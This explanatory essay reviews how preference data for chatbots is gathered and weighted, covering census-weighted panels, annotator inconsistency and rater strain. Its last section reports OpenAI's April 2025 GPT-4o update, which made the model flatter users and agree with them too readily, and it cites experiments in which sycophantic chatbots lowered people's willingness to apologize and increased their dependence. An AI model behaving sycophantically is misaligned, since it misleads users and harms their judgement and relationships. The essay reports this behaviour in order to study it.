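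HUMAINE averages skills across groups before calculating win rates, so its score can differ from the share of people who prefer a model. In the earlier example, an option worth +1 to 70% of people and −3 to the other 30% wins 52.6% of choices, although its average utility is −0.2. If those were two age groups and ties were impossible, HUMAINE's method would average their preferences first and, given enough data, predict that the option wins only 45% of the time. It would rank the option by average utility, which ordinary pooled comparisons cannot reveal. This works only for disagreement between the recorded groups. If two people of the same age band, ethnicity and party disagree, the method still treats their disagreement as noise. HUMAINE's groups also probably differ much less than the two in this example, so the effect on the published ranking may be small.

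### What changed with age, and what people could not judge

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models under the statistical model. DeepSeek's V3 came second. Many lower-ranked models had scores too close to separate. These models are all outdated now, but the differences between groups are still of interest.

Petrova and colleagues measured disagreement by how far a model's rank in one group was from its overall rank, ignoring direction. The average difference was 2.8 places when people were grouped by age, 1.5 by politics and 1.3 by ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in both countries.

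Some of this movement must be chance, since a tiny change in score can move a model several places when many models have nearly equal scores. The paper does not report how much the rankings would have shifted if all groups had agreed. But the groups were of similar size, so chance alone probably doesn't explain why age produced about twice as much movement as ethnicity.

The choice of question also changed the ranking. Grok 3 came second on task performance but eighth on communication style. Magistral Medium came second on how smoothly it adapted and twelfth on trust and safety.

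Participants declared a tie 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner, but 65% of the time on trust and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that either the models are similarly safe or ordinary conversations seldom give people a reason to notice a difference. The second explanation seems likely for a conversation about football, for example, although the study cannot distinguish between the two. The researchers recommend testing such qualities with conversations designed to bring them out.

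With so many ties, the choice of summary measure also matters more. If a model wins 23% of the trust comparisons, loses 12% and ties the rest, it scores 55.5% when a tie counts as half a win and 66% when ties are dropped. If the developer dropped the ties and announced that two thirds of people found the model more trustworthy, that figure would cover only the roughly one third of comparisons in which people saw a difference.

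### What the weights leave out

Census weights correct the mix of ages in a panel, but its older members may still differ from older people in general. People over 55 who do paid studies on Prolific are probably more at ease with computers than others their age. In the example with three age groups, 42% of the older panel members preferred A. If the true figure for everyone over 55 were 50%, then 52.5% of the whole population would prefer A, and the weighted estimate of 49.3% would be further from the truth than the unweighted 50.7%.

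HUMAINE's weights also cover only age, ethnicity and politics. Petrova and colleagues suggest adding gender, education and socioeconomic status. They describe all the weights as census data, but neither country's census asks about party allegiance, so the political weights must come from another source. The formulas have no separate term for country, and the paper does not state how much the US counts relative to the UK, which has about a fifth as many people.

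Another assumption is that the adjustments add up, so that being over 55 has the same effect on a Democrat as on a Republican. The researchers checked this with tie rates. Interactions between age and politics accounted for 7% of the variation between groups in the US, but interactions between politics and ethnicity accounted for 50% in the UK. Some of the British groups were tiny, with only 26 observations for Black supporters of Reform UK, so part of the 50% is probably noise. The check also does not show whether the adjustments add up for people's choice of model, which the ranking depends on.

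The census weights don't adjust the mix of prompts. An AI model classified 71.5% of the conversations as seeking information and 2.4% as technical assistance. That is probably closer to everyday use than Arena's mix, in which a third of the votes concern software. But people paid to talk to a chatbot for a quarter of an hour may choose different topics from people who open one because they need something.

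All three researchers work for Prolific, which charges for recruiting study participants, so the company benefits from the conclusion that carefully recruited participants are better than anonymous volunteers. The argument about self-selected voters is sound regardless, and the researchers released their data, so others can check the results.

### Mixes of models that hold up across groups

Khalaf and colleagues used HUMAINE's public data in February 2026 to look for a result that depends less on the exact weights. They began with maximal lotteries. In voting theory, a maximal lottery is a mix that no other mix beats, and it is also the target of Nash learning without a penalty. Adding an exact copy of a model doesn't change the other models' shares of the mix.

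But a maximal lottery can change abruptly with the weights. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with three models and two groups of users.

| Comparison | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 preferred to model 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 2 preferred to model 3 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 1 preferred to model 3 | 80% | 20% |

If English speakers make up 51% of the population, model 1 beats both rivals and the lottery always selects it. If they make up 49%, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, and the preferences form a cycle. The lottery then selects models 1 and 3 with probability 49.5% each and model 2 with probability 1%. Population estimates are often not accurate enough to distinguish 51% from 49%.

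A robust lottery maximizes the worst win rate over a range of possible weights. The analyst chooses ρ, the share of the total weight that may move from some groups to others. At ρ = 0 the result is the ordinary maximal lottery, and at ρ = 1 any weights are possible. In the example with ρ = 1, the best mix is two thirds model 1 and one third model 2. This mix wins at least 40% of comparisons against any opponent in both groups, while model 1 alone would win only 20% against model 3 among Spanish speakers. Both groups strongly prefer model 1 to model 2, but model 2 gets a third of the mix because it does well against model 3.

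For HUMAINE, Khalaf and colleagues kept 15 models and divided the participants by ethnicity. The largest group cast 62% of the votes and the smallest 6%. The researchers calculated the lotteries from 80% of the votes and tested them on the rest. As they increased ρ, the lotteries included more models. The win rate rose in the groups the original lottery had served worst and fell modestly in those it had served best. They also divided the participants by politics, but not by age, where Petrova and colleagues had found the most disagreement.

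A robust lottery still requires someone to decide which groups to protect. A company that can send different requests to different models could use the lottery directly, but a school that has to choose a single chatbot can use it only as a shortlist.

### Asking people in more countries

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had already asked people in many more places, recruiting 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific in late 2023. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up on personalization, describes the original UK and US samples as 300 people each, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, Kirk and colleagues set quotas to give each region similar numbers, since Europeans would otherwise have dominated.

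Participants first described their values and what they wanted from an AI system. They then had up to six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. In the first turn, up to four of 21 models replied, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded strength of preference, although Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it makes ratings noisier.

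The ranking changed with the region. Compared with its overall rank, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower in the US, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. The ranking also changed with the type of conversation. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse. Rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied considerably, so some of the regional shifts may be chance.

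Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting different samples choose one model for everyone. Samples of 100 American men tended to choose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by representative samples of the same size. Samples of 100 white Americans chose slightly better models for the population as a whole than representative samples did, but worse ones for everyone who was not white. Even the most popular model in the US sample was people's top choice only 45% of the time it appeared.

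*PLURAL* (2026), a newer dataset about values in different countries, criticizes PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries and for lacking variety in values. For the second criticism, it cites *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a project led by researchers at Meta, which traced the lack of variety to the responses people were comparing. Recruiting more people would not have changed those responses.

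Their evidence came partly from a survey of 15,000 people, made up of nationally representative samples of 3,000 each in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and chose among four short responses. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers had selected the other three to express opposing values, such as religion and tradition versus secular reasoning, or a balance between them.

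People within each country differed widely in the values they preferred, but the spread was similar in all five countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompts were about everyday matters and not politics. A developer who treated each country as having one set of preferences would miss most of the disagreement. English answers from 21 language models varied much less, and covered only 41% of people's preferences on the two main value dimensions.

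Zhang and colleagues left every choice of the default Llama answer out of that figure, since including it would have given one side of each value dimension an extra option. The figure therefore does not mean that most people disliked the models' usual answers. Participants had chosen the default answer 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Countries differed considerably in how much people liked the default, but little in the values people chose among the other responses. Some of the gap could be due to language, as half of the Indian participants read the responses in Hindi.

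The lack of variety also limits what a model can learn from comparisons. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. They then used DPO to train a small Llama model to express traditional values, with GPT-4o choosing the preferred responses. With PRISM's original responses, the trained model gave the more traditional answer in 56% of comparisons with the untrained one, where 50% would mean no change. With the more varied responses, it did so in 81%. Even a perfectly representative panel could not have closed this gap, because people can choose only from the responses they are shown.

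They used the more varied responses to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For this dataset they changed the target population, asking the recruiting company to match each country's users of generative AI by age, gender and education. They used the census mainly for ethnicity, because they had no data on the ethnicity of users. The annotators differed considerably from this target, so they also released smaller subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Annotators needed some English even to judge responses in Hindi or Portuguese, which excluded many people in India and Brazil.

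### Is the census the right target?

The projects aimed at different populations: residents of two countries, similar numbers of people from each world region, and users of AI. The choice of population can decide which model wins. In the example with three age groups, only 49.3% of residents preferred A, so B won. If 45% of a chatbot's users were under 35 and only 20% were 55 or over, 52.9% of users would prefer A. The company could then correctly claim that its users prefer A, even though a ministry could correctly report that the public prefers B.

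Coyne's three roles for annotators help with this choice because each role requires different people. When annotators extend the designers' judgement, designers should pick people likely to judge as they would, and may overrule them. A sample matched to the census would suit this role poorly, since most of its members have no reason to share the designers' views.

When annotators provide evidence, researchers should choose them to suit the question. To judge a fact such as the correct dose of a medicine, annotators need relevant knowledge. Coyne argues that a wide range of people matters more than the right proportions for finding harms that outsiders might overlook. A group that makes up 1% of the population would have about one member in a representative sample of 100, which is too few to reveal much about the harms its members face. To learn what a community believes or prefers, researchers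 usually use a representative sample of that community.

The third role is authority, in which annotators act as a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give the developer a reason to comply even when it disagrees. Coyne argues that annotators can have this authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the public, and that the developer probably also has to agree to it. The table lists each of his recommendations with the population it implies.

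| Role | Example of a question | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | People who judge as the designers would |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this dose correct? | People with the relevant knowledge |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat a song's offensive words? | A representative sample of that community |
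| Authority | Should the chatbot state who won a disputed election, or decline to answer? | A random or representative sample of the public the decision affects |

HUMAINE fits the third row best. It asked participants for their own opinions, removed people for low effort but not for disagreeing, and weighted the answers to the census, as a pollster would. The census is a sensible target for estimating what American and British adults prefer, but it is less suitable for a product with users all over the world, since the two countries have about one in twenty of the world's people.

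The participants had no authority in Coyne's sense, because nobody selected them at random from the public and no developer had agreed to follow their verdict. If they did have authority, weighting would be harder to defend. A pollster can count one person's answer three times as much as another's to get an accurate estimate, but members of a legislature would expect equal votes. A developer who wanted a binding decision from the public would do better to draw a representative group than to weight an unrepresentative one.

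Coyne recommends using different annotators for different qualities instead of putting every judgement through one process. In HUMAINE, for example, health was the most common subject of conversation, at 12.9%, and the trust question asked participants to judge reliability along with ethics and safety. A developer can learn from a census-weighted sample which health answers people prefer, but would have to ask pharmacists whether the doses in those answers are right.

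## Annotators who answer the same question differently

Weighting a panel of annotators cannot correct an answer that the same person would have reversed the next day. In their ICML paper *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many annotations do not record a preference at all, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine people's answers.

### Four kinds of answer

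Survey researchers have worried about this since at least 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the earlier and later answers were only weakly related, which suggested that many people had no settled opinion. When people with no opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, their answers are called non-attitudes. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the other answers.

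A constructed preference is one a person works out on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that people would choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had rejected. People also choose differently when told a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when told it has a "10% mortality rate".

Ghafouri and colleagues use these ideas to sort annotations into four categories. They treat the categories as a continuum and accept that most people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

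| Category | Typical sign | Recommended handling |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Very different answers about something that offers little to prefer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Answers that change with wording or context | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Answers that make no sense for the content, such as a high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
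| Genuine preference | Answers that stay stable over time and across wordings | Train on it, and represent disagreement between people |

Asking an annotator the same question twice can't reveal whether other annotators interpret it differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may be consistent while answering different questions. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports disagreement among consistent annotators. They rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and no repeated rating moved by more than one point. But agreement between annotators on overall similarity was only 0.37, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

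### What counts as the same question

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two public datasets. In PRISM, participants scored chatbot responses on a slider. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to measure how close two prompts were in meaning, with a similarity threshold of 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if the same person's two scores were at least 15 points apart. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

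Neither figure is an error rate. In 71 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the two responses were not identical, so the person may simply have liked one better. A robustness check in the appendix also lists 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same threshold, 55% of them inconsistent, with no explanation for the much larger count. PRISM's participants scored several responses to every prompt, so there are tens of thousands of pairs that share a prompt. If the larger count includes those pairs, many of its gaps are ordinary preferences.

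The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from benign to clearly harmful, and kept up to two of them. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt to be more harmful. An annotator who scores that prompt much higher has done the task well. Such scores account for about 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies, which leaves at most 134, or 20% of the observations.

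The other three pairs are better evidence, because Ghafouri and colleagues considered the two prompts equivalent.

| Subject of both prompts | Average harm ratings | People whose two ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

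One person gave the two reactor prompts scores of 100 and 0. That is a large difference, but a single researcher decided that the prompts were equivalent, which is partly a matter of judgement. One prompt mentioned ignoring alarms and the other maximizing power output, so some readers may have taken the second for an engineering question.

### The 44 repeated ratings

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, response and model were identical. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one moment and evasive at another.

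The paper classifies 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These labels depend on how a coder read the content, since nobody asked the annotators what they had been thinking. The paper reports no agreement rate between coders. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were labeled non-attitudes, but this follows almost automatically from the coding rule, which counts a large gap as a non-attitude if the content gives people nothing to prefer.

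Only 4 of the 44 cases concerned contested values, where the paper argues the problem matters most. The 44 cases also cannot be used to estimate how common inconsistency is, because the researchers had discarded every pair with a gap of less than 15 points.

The 44 may not all be ratings from different occasions. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants scored two responses from the same model side by side, and two short replies can easily be identical. Some of the gaps may therefore be between two sliders on the same screen. Kirk and colleagues did not show participants the numbers, so a person who meant to give equal scores had to match the slider positions by eye. The three scores for the greeting, however, must have come from at least two screens.

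In a cleaner test, described in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons that difference could be chance.

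Leaving ties aside, we would expect people to repeat their choice 68% of the time if they had a usual favourite in every comparison and chose it 80% of the time. We would expect the same rate if they had a firm preference in 36% of comparisons and flipped a coin in the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues would accept training on the weak preferences in the first case but would want to exclude the coin flips in the second. A third judgement would not distinguish the cases, since both imply three matching choices 52% of the time. With four judgements the rates would be 41% and 44%, so a developer would need many repeated comparisons to tell them apart. Some reversals may also be real changes of mind, including some caused by using the model.

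### Are consistent annotators stricter?

The paper's most consequential results are that more consistent annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher, and that removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. Neither result uses repeated ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or child harm, and calculated for each annotator *a* and theme *t*

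$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t}=\frac{\text{variance of }a\text{'s ratings within theme }t}{\text{expected variance of as many of }a\text{'s ratings picked at random}}$$

A low ratio means the person gave similar scores to every prompt on the theme. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a careful annotator may have good reason to score them differently.

The measure can also make strict people look more consistent than lenient ones. Suppose there are 12 prompts, six on crime with true harm levels from 4 to 9 and six on other subjects with levels from 1 to 6. A strict annotator gives 100 to every prompt at level 4 or above and 0 to the rest, for an average rating of 75. A lenient annotator does the same from level 7, for an average of 25. Both always follow their own standard. The strict annotator gives all the crime prompts 100, so the ratio for that theme is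 0. The lenient annotator gives half of them 100 and half 0, so the ratio is about 1.5, which under the paper's interpretation is less consistent than random grouping.

This example does not prove the same thing happened in PluriHarms, where the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. But until someone reproduces that correlation with repeated ratings of the same prompts, it is weak evidence that unreliable annotators are lenient.

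The 18.6% figure is also hard to match to the details. Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators at the median, repeatedly drew five people from each half, and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing from only the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%), and drawing from only the less consistent half changed 11 (7.3%). The published figure is close to the sum of these percentages, but removing the less consistent half seems to have flipped about one label in nine. Similarly, 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

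Even one in nine is a lot for a safety dataset, but PluriHarms is unusually sensitive to such changes because Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of the prompts to fall near the middle of the harm scale.

### Filtering annotators changes the estimand

Suppose a developer could measure annotators' consistency perfectly. On some prompt, 58% of the consistent half and 30% of the inconsistent half judge the request harmful. That is 44% of all annotators, so the majority label is "harmless". Removing the inconsistent half changes the label to "harmful", although nobody has changed their mind.

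The new label may be more useful, but it describes only what consistent annotators think. Similarly, in a drug trial, the effect in patients who would keep taking their tablets is a different quantity from the effect in everyone enrolled. The developer should state the filter as part of the population and also report the result without it.

Whether to filter out inconsistent annotators depends on which of Coyne's roles they have. If they extend the designers' judgement, removing them improves the measurement. If they represent the public, someone who is torn about a question still belongs to the population. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted their inconsistency ratio, so their filter would not obviously exclude one social group, but it would still exclude lenient annotators more often than strict ones.

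A developer can also change the estimand by filtering comparisons. Because the "slightly better" choices were unstable, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its reward model on just 291 comparisons in which people had called one response much better. Its accuracy of 72.8% therefore applies only to clear preferences.

### Objections and replies

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the objection that inconsistencies average out in a large dataset. Random ones do, at least in a single comparison. If a fifth of answers are coin flips and 70% of the others favour response A, A still wins with 66%. They reply that some inconsistencies are systematic, and their equivalent prompts include an example of each kind. Many people gave the two app prompts very different scores, but the averages were only a point apart. The averages for the reactor prompts were 15 points apart, and hiring more annotators would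 not close that gap. The reply is right in principle, though one pair of prompts cannot show how common systematic inconsistencies are.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) also found that changing the form of the task can change average scores. New annotators who read PRISM responses as text gave almost the same average scores as the original participants, but those who listened to the responses scored them about 7 points higher.

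A more technical objection is that a richer statistical model could account for the inconsistencies, for example by giving each annotator their own parameters. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the four kinds of answer need different treatment, and that inconsistency tends towards leniency, which a standard noise model handles badly. The first point is convincing, because a model can estimate how much someone's answers vary but not whether the variable answers should count. The second is weaker, because a separate strictness parameter for each annotator could handle lenient people, and the evidence for this tendency comes from the doubtful measure of consistency.

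The annotators might not have been paying attention, and this is the objection Ghafouri and colleagues answer least successfully. They say that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, but they do not break down their results by those checks. They also point out that inconsistency varies with wording and content, but inattention could explain that too, since a careless reader may react to one alarming word. Someone who scores a greeting at 10 and later at 100 may have no preference or may be rushing, and we cannot tell which from the scores alone.

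In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty annotators chose between two responses and then had to justify their choice, but on some trials the page showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. This is not an error rate for preference data, because ordinary annotation tasks do not swap people's choices, and a person can forget a choice she made for good reasons.

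The objection about cost is the easiest to answer. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project would add $250. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator. That is enough to estimate consistency across a large team but too few to judge individuals, since with 20 repeats an agreement rate of 70% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

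None of this shows how much a trained model would change. Ghafouri and colleagues did not retrain a reward model and acknowledge that nobody knows whether filtering or weighting by consistency would improve one. Their datasets also contain scores for single items, while developers usually train on choices between two responses. Wu trained reward models on such choices after reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10% at random lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. Reversing the 30% of pairs that were hardest to separate almost destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the easiest 30% left it largely intact. People are also least consistent on close comparisons, but reversing every label is much harsher than answering at random, which would get about half of them right.

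### Prompts with several acceptable answers

An annotator may also have a clear view that the question does not let her express. If she has to choose between two good responses, she must reject one. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead let 20 people in Malaysia mark each of three responses as acceptable or not. The paper illustrates the idea with the date of the country's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

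Three people judged the responses to each of 107 prompts. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three people. Chua and colleagues interpret this as a hidden consensus that a single winner would conceal. But participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If each person had accepted responses independently at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two responses that a majority accepted. The 79% therefore shows that people found most of the responses acceptable, but not, by itself, that they shared a way of looking at the question.

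The study is better evidence about the variable. In 70% of the 321 cases where a person judged the responses to a prompt, they accepted more than one. A forced choice would have recorded one winner each time and hidden that another response was also acceptable. Acceptability and preference are different variables, so a developer who reports that people preferred response A to response B has not shown that they would find B unacceptable.

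Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model either. They argue that aggregation discards the other acceptable responses. This applies to a system that keeps only the winner, but a reward model scores every response and may score two almost equally. They propose that future training should preserve the whole set of valid responses, but they don't offer a method.

### Annotators under strain

Some annotators read distressing material for hours, often for low pay. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained strain could make them favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a share *f* of judgements comes from people under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing such a response by δ, the overall share choosing it becomes

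$$\bar p=p_0+f\delta$$

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the share without strain. With *f* = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. A reward model that fits this split gives the supportive response a lead of 0.12. With the penalty β at 0.1, training would then make that response 3.3 times as likely relative to the other. More annotators would not remove the shift if they worked under the same conditions.

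The arithmetic is sound, but the values of *f* and δ are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from annotators. The evidence they cite for psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers review violent and abusive posts. They acknowledge that direct evidence about people who compare chatbot responses is limited.

The rest of the paper is a plan for an audit, with five predictions. One is that a model affected in this way would be unusually validating when users are distressed but not when they ask neutral questions. A proposed pilot would test 200 prompts on three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, from successive stages of its training. It would check whether the proposed measures of emotional style work, but could not show that annotators' strain had caused any difference. The most direct prediction is that annotators increasingly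 prefer validating responses as they are exposed to more distressing material. Testing it would require each annotator's choices over time and a record of what else they had read at work, which developers and their contractors do not normally publish.

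## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: immediate approval and later benefit

People who rate a response as soon as they have read it may approve of something that does them little good later. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after a test in which users liked the update. Four days later, the company began withdrawing it because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April) and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May).

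### What OpenAI changed and what its tests showed

OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models with several reward signals. Each signal scores a response on a different quality, such as correctness, safety or whether users like it, and the weights on the signals shape the finished model. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

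For example, suppose the main signal scores a balanced response one point above a flattering one, while two new signals each score the flattering one two points higher. If a developer gives one new signal 20% of the weight, the balanced response still leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If each new signal gets 20%, the flattering response leads by 0.2 points. OpenAI's posts do not give the actual weights, and the changes to memory and data would have worked differently from an extra signal.

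Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares a new version with the current one among real users. It usually judges such tests by thumbs ratings, choices between two responses side by side, and patterns of use. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked to the model reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

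OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more influence, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

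In its first post, OpenAI attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. That can be only part of the explanation, because OpenAI saw the problem after just two days of monitoring the full rollout, and some of its testers had sensed it earlier. A different measure, or a larger and more varied group of users, might have revealed it without a longer test.

### The estimand tested and the estimand implied

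OpenAI did not state an estimand for the update, but its posts describe the tests and the company's goals well enough to reconstruct two.

| Attribute | What the A/B test addressed | What OpenAI's stated goals implied |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | The updated GPT-4o, compared with the version in use | The same two versions, as people use them over months |
| People | A small number of users and, for thumbs data, only those who chose to rate | All of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week |
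| Variable | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage | Whether ChatGPT helps people "explore ideas, make decisions, or envision possibilities" |
| Time | During the test, often just after a response | Long enough to show how people's use of ChatGPT evolves |
| Summary measure | Aggregate figures for each metric | Not stated |

A thumbs-up is easy to collect and comes from the person who wrote the prompt. But most people who like a response don't press a button, and a change in the model can alter who does, so a new version can get a better rating while satisfying fewer people. Suppose 10,000 people use each of two versions. The old version satisfies 7,000 of them, and 1% of those leave a thumbs-up. The new version satisfies only 6,000 but pleases them more, and 2% of those leave a thumbs-up. If 2% of dissatisfied users leave a thumbs-down in both cases, the old version gets 70 thumbs-up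 and 60 thumbs-down, or 54% positive, and the new version gets 120 and 80, or 60% positive.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They used an AI classifier to find conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, or in which users left moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Positive ratings were also more common than average where the transcript showed that a user had actually adopted a false belief. But they were much less common than average where users had acted on the chatbot's words in a way that did not fit their own values, for example by sending a partner a message it had drafted.

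The last result is less informative than it looks, because the classifier often recognized such cases by the user's expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to leave a thumbs-up. It does suggest that ratings can reflect harm that users discover before rating. A user who still believes something false has no reason to complain. Sharma and colleagues also warn that people who leave ratings differ from Claude's users in general, and that the mix of rated conversations may change as models improve. If basic failures become rarer, for instance, other kinds of conversation will make up more of the data.

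### Approval compared with other outcomes

Observational data cannot show how the same users would have rated a less flattering response. Experiments can come closer to showing this because researchers decide which chatbot each person talks to.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict with another person and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half of the participants talked to a version of GPT-4o that endorsed their actions, and the other half talked to a version that did not. On seven-point scales, the group with the sycophantic version rated its responses 0.46 points higher in quality and were 0.61 points more inclined to use it again. They also considered themselves 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the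 relationship.

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and each read either a sycophantic or a critical response. Participants again rated the sycophantic response higher in quality. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read the sycophantic response apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read the critical one.

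These outcomes are separate from approval, but participants reported them within minutes, so they are not later benefits. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so it may have been reasonable for some participants to be less willing to apologize. The comparison was also extreme. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained in an earlier version of the paper that they had instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore estimates the effect of endorsement compared with condemnation, and few developers would consider releasing a chatbot that condemned its users.

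Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed people for longer and used a neutral chatbot as the main comparison. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. After each session, people with the sycophantic chatbot found the conversation more helpful and felt better understood than people with the neutral one. But over the three weeks they reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7).

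In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say they did so because it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

The harm in the three-week study was small. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to measure social satisfaction only as an exploratory outcome. Of their four main outcomes, only people's inclination to seek advice from the chatbot rather than from friends and family clearly differed between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The sycophantic chatbot did not measurably affect intellectual humility or how well people felt understood by others. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do damage, so the result does not cover requests for recipes or help with a spreadsheet.

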